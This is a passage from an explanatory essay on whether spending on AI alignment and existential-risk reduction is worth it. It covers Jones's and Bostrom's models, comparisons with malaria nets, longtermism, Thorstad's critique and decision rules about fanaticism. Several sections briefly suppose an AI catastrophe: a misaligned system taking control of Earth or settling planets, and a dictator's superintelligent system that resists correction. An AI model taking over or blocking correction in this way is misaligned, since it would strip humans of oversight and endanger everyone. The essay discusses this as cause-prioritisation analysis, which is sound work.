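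To give a fuller answer, he has to specify how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

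| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% of GDP is right.

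The runs in which the best spending is zero combine a low risk with an ineffective way of reducing it. Jones's rough test for them multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the length of the period in years, and the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In the baseline the numbers are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, for a product of 3. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the product from 3 to 0.3, so the best spending is zero. Making the money five times less effective instead reduces it from 3 to 0.6, with the same result.

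The factor of 10 in the March 2025 draft seems to be a mistake. Ten years of spending buy ten times as much safety as one year, but they also cost ten times as much consumption. The draft appears to count the extra safety but not the extra cost. Counting both would cancel the 10 and reduce the baseline product from 3 to 0.3.

The mismatch also shows up in dollars. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at the consumption figure Jones uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Counting the full cost changes the answer as much as making the risk ten times smaller. A 1% risk would then justify no spending, as in the 0.1% row of the table, and it would take a 5% risk to justify spending 8.3% of GDP. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeated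 his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

Correcting the model doesn't make alignment work a waste of money, because Jones is also pessimistic about how much spending can lower the risk. On his baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion, or about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, would lower it by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their package, which covers more than AI, to achieve at least 20 times as much for the same sum. The two calculations use similar values for a life and differ mainly in how much they assume spending reduces risk. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars also achieves hardly more than the second or the hundredth. But alignment is a small field, and its most useful projects may still lack funding. If so, the first few billion could be well worth spending even if 1% of GDP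 is far too much.

### What people alive today stand to gain from AI

If AI also makes people richer and healthier, those alive today might reasonably accept some risk for those benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tries to work out how much. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He calls the risk figures completely made up, and uses them to show what the answer depends on.

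How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how much they value becoming very rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best plan is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of killing everyone. Suppose instead that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so that extra consumption soon adds little. In Jones's standard version of this assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should not start at all under either assumption.

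In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. If wellbeing has a ceiling and AI brings only growth, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9%, or 1.9% if extra consumption loses its value faster. These limits rise to 29% and 26.5% if AI also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years instead of 100. Longer lives raise the limits so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do when people are already rich.

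Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 now. If the only choice is to launch the system immediately or never, launching it gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

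The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the limit falling to 33% if people gain only 20 extra years. Bostrom also notes that his probability could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the 97% limit would allow a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people so that the other four could live 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that adding up expected years leaves out something they care about. Jones mentions a similar limitation in his own model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population.

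None of this makes alignment less valuable. A patient who would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery would still prefer a surgeon who can lower it to 19%. The benefits of AI make preventing a catastrophe more valuable, because people would lose the long and prosperous lives they might have had as well as the lives they have now. Jones leaves safety work out of his model, but he adds that it might be best to delay using AI until that work can't lower the risk any further.

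The benefits of superintelligence affect how much delay is justified. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year is worthwhile for people alive today only if the delay lowers the risk of extinction by at least roughly three quarters of a percentage point. Alignment research that makes a system safer without delaying it doesn't have to meet this condition.

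In Bostrom's simplest timing model, safety work lowers the risk a little each year while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 5%, there should be no delay. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life but more than three times the actual number of deaths in the first year. With the actual current death rate of 0.76%, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Even someone who cares only about existing people could therefore support a delay of several years, if the risk is as high as 20% and research during the delay steadily reduces it.

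Bostrom thinks a short pause would probably be most useful after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks an AI catastrophe could well kill him before he turns 65, still reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI. In *full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

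### Alignment or malaria nets

Nanda allows that someone could accept his argument and still consider global poverty the bigger problem. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't show otherwise, because it tests whether a measure saves American lives for less than $7 million each. Donors willing to help people in any country can save lives for far less. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the malaria nets it funded through the Against Malaria Foundation between 2022 and 2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives a 2024 example in which preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria saves a life for about $3,000.

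We can compare alignment with these programmes by working out how much a cut in extinction risk would cost if it saved lives at the same price. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save an expected 820,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Saving that many people with nets, at $5,500 per life, would cost about $4.5 billion. An alignment project that achieves the cut for less than that therefore saves more lives per dollar, in expectation, than nets do.

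| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Break-even cost at $5,500 a life | Break-even cost at $3,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $45 billion | $25 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $45 million | $25 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |

By this standard, Shulman and Thornley's package is poor value for a donor, even though it passes the government's test. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide, so at $400 billion the package costs $80,000 per life. With their preferred cut of 0.5 points it costs $16,000, still about three times the cost of saving a life with nets. The $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by 1 in 2,750 to save lives as cheaply as nets do, compared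 with 1 in 65,000 to pass the government's test. A government might therefore be right to fund alignment research that a donor should pass over.

The earlier example of 600 extra alignment workers, each of whom lowers the risk by 1 in 600,000 over a career, looks much better. Suppose that each worker costs $200,000 a year for 40 years, or $8 million in all. Each would save about 13,700 lives in expectation, at nearly $600 per life. Nets would save about 1,450 lives for the same money. But if the baseline risk is ten times lower than in the example, each worker would save only about 1,370 lives, slightly fewer than nets would. The result depends on the baseline risk, which nobody has measured, whereas GiveWell describes the evidence for nets as exceptionally strong.

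Counting years of life instead of lives also favours the nets, because malaria kills mostly children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose 40, the break-even cost of a 1 in 10,000 cut in risk falls from $4.5 billion to $3 billion. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would not reverse this, because they would also make saving a child from malaria more valuable. That child would be alive to benefit from superintelligence if it goes well.

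For very large budgets, $5,500 is probably too low an estimate of the cost of saving a life by other means. GiveWell reports that about $303 million, or 71% of the funds it directed over the period, went to programmes outside its top charities, which implies a total of about $430 million. Spending $4.5 billion on nets and similar programmes would be more than ten times that total, and each further life would cost more to save as the best opportunities ran out. A foundation or government with billions to spend would have to compare alignment with those more expensive opportunities. A donor with $10,000 can still buy nets at close to the current price, so alignment is the better choice only if the gift can be expected to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 4.5 billion.

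## What future generations add to the case

If humanity dies out, the 8.2 billion people now alive lose the rest of their lives, and nobody lives after them. The calculations for present people leave out the loss of future lives. Some philosophers think this loss is so large that the deaths of people now alive are a tiny part of the total.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that they are the dominant one. Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They suggest that the far future begins about a century from now, and they apply the claim to a few important decisions: which causes a society or a donor should fund, and which career a graduate should choose.

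### The argument from the size of the future

The argument has four premises:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives will be good on average, and a world with more good lives in it is better.
3. A benefit matters as much in a million years as it does tomorrow.
4. We can do something now that makes a catastrophe less likely.

If we rank options by expected value, lowering the probability of extinction is worth the size of the reduction multiplied by the number of lives at stake.

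In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley present equal concern for people, whenever they live, as a moral claim, and the argument depends on it. If we discount future lives by just 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population is worth no more than one undiscounted century. Almost all philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, but economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of specialists agreed with a zero rate.

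Estimates of the number of future lives vary enormously. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arrived at the figure of more than 10^16 mentioned earlier, and that leaves out space settlement and conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill take these scenarios from work by Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
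| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The largest of these scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total, whatever credences we give the other rows, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, but repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 so that the case doesn't depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches 10^14 without space travel by assuming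 a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century.

With numbers like these, tiny reductions in risk outweigh large benefits to people alive now. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 80 lives if we count only people alive today, a million if 10^14 future lives are at stake, and ten quadrillion if 10^24 are.

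Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard evidence on how much AI safety work achieves for its cost, so they choose figures they consider very cautious. They assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or 100 lives on their lowest. The same $100 spent on malaria nets would save 0.025 lives, at the $4,000 per life they use. By their figures, AI safety is the only one of the three causes that does more good than the nets on the lowest estimate, since pandemic preparedness and asteroid detection both do less.

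If we counted only people alive today, spending $1 billion on AI alignment would save about 82,000 lives in expectation, while spending it on bed nets would save 250,000. Counting about 25 billion future people, far fewer than 10^14, is enough to reverse the result. At ten billion people per century, that many would live over the next two and a half centuries.

### People who will never exist

Many people doubt that people who are never born lose anything. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for those it kills, but on this view it does not harm the people who would have been born later. Someone who holds this view can still accept the case for protecting people alive today, but counting 10^14 possible future people does not strengthen it.

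Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. They reply that an AI catastrophe need not leave the world empty. A system that has taken over might settle other planets and fill them with AI workers, who could be conscious. Or an authoritarian leader might use superintelligent AI to crush his rivals and then hand power to a successor system that shares his ideology. Both futures would contain a vast population, and what we do now would affect how well those lives go.

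The two futures would still contain different individuals, so they cannot be compared on the strictest person-affecting views. This is awkward for climate policy. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, but any serious policy against it also changes who is born, so the futures with and without the policy could not be compared either. Greaves and MacAskill prefer "wide" versions of these views, which match members of one population with members of the other and compare how well off they are.

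Their reply works, but it supports a narrower set of projects. On a person-affecting view, if the AI systems that replace us feel nothing, a takeover that kills everyone is no different from any other extinction, and only the deaths count. The dictator's future does contain people who suffer, but alignment research may not prevent it, because his AI does what he intends. Preventing that outcome depends on who controls the technology, which is mostly a matter for policy.

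### If the risk never falls

People who think the future is enormously valuable often think the present is very dangerous. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this level of risk can greatly weaken the longtermist case for prevention, because if every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity won't last long whatever we do now.

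Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

Now suppose we remove a fraction X of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they are. The risk falls from r to (1 − X)r, so the probability of getting through this century rises by Xr. The gain is:

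Xr × v / r = Xv

The gain from removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. At a risk of 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival secures an average of five centuries, so the gain is 0.1v, where v is the value of one century. At a risk of 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival secures an average of 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v.

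A tenth of a century of human life is still about a billion lives, at ten billion per century. But with 10^14 lives at stake, the same two-point reduction would be worth two trillion lives. At that rate, a future that large would have to last 10,000 centuries, which would require an average risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

More optimistic assumptions help less than we might expect. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction gains 4.5v. Thorstad also finds that removing a tenth of the risk in every century gains only five ninths of v.

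### The time of perils

The main reply is that the risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through that period, it may be safe for a very long time.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, surviving this century secures about 10,000 centuries instead of five. Removing a tenth of the current risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is now 200v instead of 0.1v. The table gives the gain under other assumptions. Its first row follows from Thorstad's formula, and the other rows are his.

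| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, because surviving this century achieves little if humanity then has to survive nineteen more like it. The risk after that period also has to be extremely low and stay low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. New technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will probably be more powerful.

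Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall anyway. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so fast. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a misaligned AI that had taken control of Earth. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the better arguments, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety.

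Aligned AI is another candidate, which Thorstad mentions but sets aside as too large a subject. A superintelligent system might manage every other existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a system in control of civilisation could monitor all of society and copy itself indefinitely, so it need never age or die. If developers build such a system this century and it works as intended, the dangerous period could be short and the later risk very low. Unlike preventing a pandemic, solving alignment might therefore also remove later dangers.

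Protecting future generations takes more than AI that does what its users want. Competing companies and countries could each have obedient systems and still fight a catastrophic war. A single system strong enough to prevent every disaster for a million years could also stop anyone from correcting its mistakes, or those of the people who set its goals. The dictator in Greaves and MacAskill's example has a system like that.

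The reply doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Suppose you give the most favourable case in the table a 1% chance and are otherwise sure the risk will stay at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 2.1v, or 21 times as much as it would be without that 1%. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario you think very unlikely, which brings back the worry about fanaticism.

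### Whether our influence lasts

Christian Tarsney's epistemic challenge to longtermism concerns how well we can predict our influence on the far future. Even if humanity survives for a million years, the predictable effects of what we do now may fade long before then. Later events may undo them, or someone else might have brought about the same result anyway.

Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of many decisions. They think the exceptions are decisions that affect which of two long-lasting states the world ends up in. Extinction is permanent, and both humanity's survival and an AI system's control of the world could last a very long time.

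A rough calculation shows how long the influence has to last. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and must benefit 25 billion people to match the same spending on malaria nets. At ten billion lives per century, that takes 250 years, so the chance of an event that erases the benefit has to be below 0.4% a year. If the $1 billion is a thousand times less effective at lowering the risk, the influence has to last 250,000 years and the annual chance must be below 1 in 250,000. Someone who expects alignment work to achieve a lot can therefore treat fading influence as a minor problem, but it is serious for anyone relying on the size of the future to make up for tiny reductions in risk.

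Rapid growth would partly offset the fading. Tarsney considers a future in which people settle space in all directions at a constant speed, so that the settled volume, and perhaps its value, grows with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that removing a tenth of a 20% risk would then gain 60.5v, even if the risk never fell. With a 2% risk, it would gain 73,505v. But the expansion has to begin soon, because humanity will probably not survive to see it if many dangerous centuries come first.

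We may also be wrong about which actions help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without realising how much good science would do. They answer that AI safety work only has to be more likely to help than to backfire, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it isn't. That seems reasonable for the field as a whole, but less so for particular projects, because researchers disagree so much about which ones are harmful.

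### How much the present should give up

If the argument succeeds, it may justify too much. With 10^14 lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 saves ten billion lives in expectation. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved, we should be willing to pay up to $55 trillion for it, roughly half of the world's annual output. With 10^24 lives at stake, no amount the world could raise would be too much.

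Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. They say a government that took the argument literally might pay scientists in even slightly risky fields to do something else, and build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would not put up with it for long, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on this argument.

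Ord disagrees that believing people matter equally whenever they live commits anyone to unlimited sacrifice. He says that believing they matter equally wherever they live doesn't either. A longtermist can accept limits on what morality demands of people, and stricter limits on what a government may force them to give up. Ord also thinks extinction would be especially bad for reasons that don't depend on counting future lives, such as that it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations. His own proposals are modest. The world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks, and he would multiply that by at least 100, with perhaps 1% of output as a longer-term goal.

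Shulman and Thornley object to the best-known longtermist argument, which depends on the enormous expected number of future lives. Ord's milder arguments avoid demanding too much, but they don't show how large a reduction in risk a government should expect for each billion dollars. Ord is right that longtermists can consistently stop short of extreme sacrifice. But once they accept a limit on sacrifice, that limit determines the budget, and it makes little difference whether 10^14 or 10^24 lives are at stake.

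Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each extra measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

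### When future people change the verdict

The table shows how much a donor should be willing to pay to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, if the alternative is malaria nets that save a life for every $5,500. The amounts are based on an assumed ten billion lives per century.

| Who counts, and what happens to the risk | Expected lives saved | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 820,000 | $4.5 billion |
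| Future people too, with a 20% risk in every century | 5 million | $27.5 billion |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk this century and 0.01% afterwards | 10 billion | $55 trillion |

If a project can achieve this reduction for less than $4.5 billion, it is better than nets even without counting future people. If it costs between $4.5 billion and $27.5 billion, counting future people makes it better than nets, even if the risk never falls. Above $27.5 billion, it is better only if the donor also gives some credence to a much safer future.

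The same is true of individual careers. With the lower baseline risk in the earlier example, an alignment worker would save slightly fewer present lives than the same money spent on nets. Counting future people raises the worker's total from about 1,370 to about 8,300, even if the risk stays at 20% in every later century, so alignment would save more lives than nets.

Some estimates of AI risk are so low that the case fails even if the future is large. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which 10^14 future lives are at stake, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 then saves a thousandth of a life on average, and bed nets save 25 times as many. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

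Some measures are justified only by their benefits to future people. For example, refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build them as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans paid an average of $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Counting future people can also change which catastrophes we should spend the most to prevent. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Because such a war could kill billions, preventing it is a high priority for someone who counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would probably shift some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and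 engineered pandemics, which Ord considers much more likely to permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

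## Decision rules for tiny probabilities of enormous value

Some of the longtermist calculations above get nearly all of their value from very unlikely futures. Critics call this reasoning fanatical. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

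A fanatic will give up a certain good for a chance of a better outcome, however small the chance, if the outcome is good enough. A person can accept long odds without being a fanatic. They might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8 billion people to saving a million for certain, but refuse to give up the million for a 1 in 10^30 chance of any prize, however large. Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it could allow a vast number of happy minds to exist in the distant future. If that number is large enough, a fanatic funds the research even when its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

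If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, anyone who maximises expected value is a fanatic. They will give up a certain outcome of value v for a probability ε of an outcome of value V, however small ε is, as long as V is larger than v divided by ε. People who reject expected value can also find fanaticism hard to avoid.

### A series of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

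| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20,000 | 10^20,000 | 2 in a billion |

Each trade looks excellent, since you give up a thousandth of your chance and get ten times as many years. But after 20,000 trades, you have exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death tonight. The same problem arises with lives saved instead of years lived, and with other numbers.

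Beckstead and Thomas identify three responses. You can accept all the trades, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse one of them, which they call timidity. A timid person thinks that, for some prize, no larger prize could make up for a slight fall in the probability of winning. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

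### What each response costs

Giving up transitivity exposes you to exploitation. Suppose you prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil can sell you the first one back for a small fee, lead you through the trades again, and collect the fee again. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes such arguments, called money pumps, in which a series of choices leads to a sure loss. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think the problems with the other two responses make it fair to take the idea more seriously.

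Recklessness leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1 in 2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1 in 4 chance of 4 units, a 1 in 8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but the prize is always finite. Whatever you win, you would rather exchange it for a fresh gamble. The gamble is therefore better than each of its possible results, which seems absurd. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless person faces gambles like this, unless they deny that an option is at least as good overall if its result is at least as good in every case.

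Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that nobody can achieve an infinite amount of good. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources on looking for the infinite prize instead of building a utopia, and would keep looking until they were completely certain that it was impossible.

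Suppose you have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to swap it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. But you can get from one to the other in small steps. First, replace the original gamble with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Then change those numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise save nobody. A timid person who refuses the swap has to reject at least one of these steps, which means refusing to save ten times as many people with probability 9.9% because one fewer would be saved with probability 0.1%.

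Being unsure which response is correct does not help much. Suppose you think recklessness is probably a mistake but give it some credence, and you handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on fairly weak assumptions, you must then be reckless yourself. On the reckless theory, there is no limit to how much a prize can matter, so a large enough prize outweighs your doubts about the theory.

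### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Most people reject fanaticism because it seems crazy. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

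His most original argument depends on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever your attitude to risk.

Suppose you can either add 1 unit of value to the world for certain or take a gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of adding 1,000. Neither option dominates the other, because the sure option is more likely to add at least 1 unit, but only the gamble can add 1,000. But the world also contains an unknown amount of value that you can't affect. Suppose this amount is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 1,000. The table shows the chance that the total reaches various levels.

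| Total value to reach | Chance with the sure option | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 501 | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| 901 | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 1% |

The gamble now does at least as well for every total from 101 upwards. The sure option keeps a small advantage at the lowest totals, because the unknown amount can't be less than 1. If the unknown amount had no lower limit, and very low and very high amounts became less likely only gradually, that advantage would disappear and the gamble would dominate. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. With a large enough prize, the gamble dominates if the middle half of the curve extends to either side of its centre by at least the sure benefit divided by the chance of winning (v/ε). For a sure benefit of 1 and a 1 in 100 chance, that is 100 units.

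Now suppose the unknown value lies in the past, in the ancient Indus Valley, and you reject fanaticism, so there is some sure good that you consider at least as good as a tiny chance of any prize. While you don't know how much value there was, dominance may still require you to take the gamble. With years of research, you could find out the exact amount, and whatever it was, you would go back to thinking the gamble no better than the sure good. You know this in advance, yet you may not be allowed to change your mind until you have done the research. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

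The best reply is that fanatics have the same problem. Kosonen's thesis includes a proof that stochastic dominance and the principle behind the Indus Valley argument together imply that fanaticism is false. A pair of St Petersburg gambles shows the conflict. A fanatic who holds one of them knows that she will win a finite prize and that, whatever its size, she would pay a small fee to exchange it for the other gamble. But before she learns the result, the two gambles are exactly alike, so paying to exchange them would be foolish. She too knows in advance that she will change her mind. Wilkinson can't restrict the principle to cases where there is a limit to how good or bad things can be, because his own argument needs an unknown amount of value with no lower limit. The Indus Valley argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer fanaticism to its rivals.

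Dominance still matters for practical choices. Wilkinson describes an unpublished manuscript by Christian Tarsney, *Exceeding Expectations*, which proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory. A person who follows it may choose any option that no other option dominates. She could take either the long shot or the sure good if nothing else in the universe were uncertain, but we are very uncertain about how many inhabited planets there are and how much value they contain. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that this uncertainty means she must take many long shots with a probability of at least 1 in a billion, and probably many with much lower probabilities.

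### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714. Kosonen describes several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people didn't worry about that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row.

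These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. Monton thinks everyone may choose their own threshold, within reason. His is high enough to dismiss Bostrom's mugger, whose promise has a 1 in 10^16 chance of being true, but not the mugger in the pub, whose story has a 1 in 10^15 chance.

Monton's main argument for discounting tiny probabilities is that we only live once. Maximising expected value tends to work well over a very long series of bets, but a person who takes extreme long shots will almost certainly die before one succeeds. Wilkinson accepts this as a reason for caution in your own life. He finds it less convincing in ethics, where countless people make separate decisions and some of their long shots can succeed.

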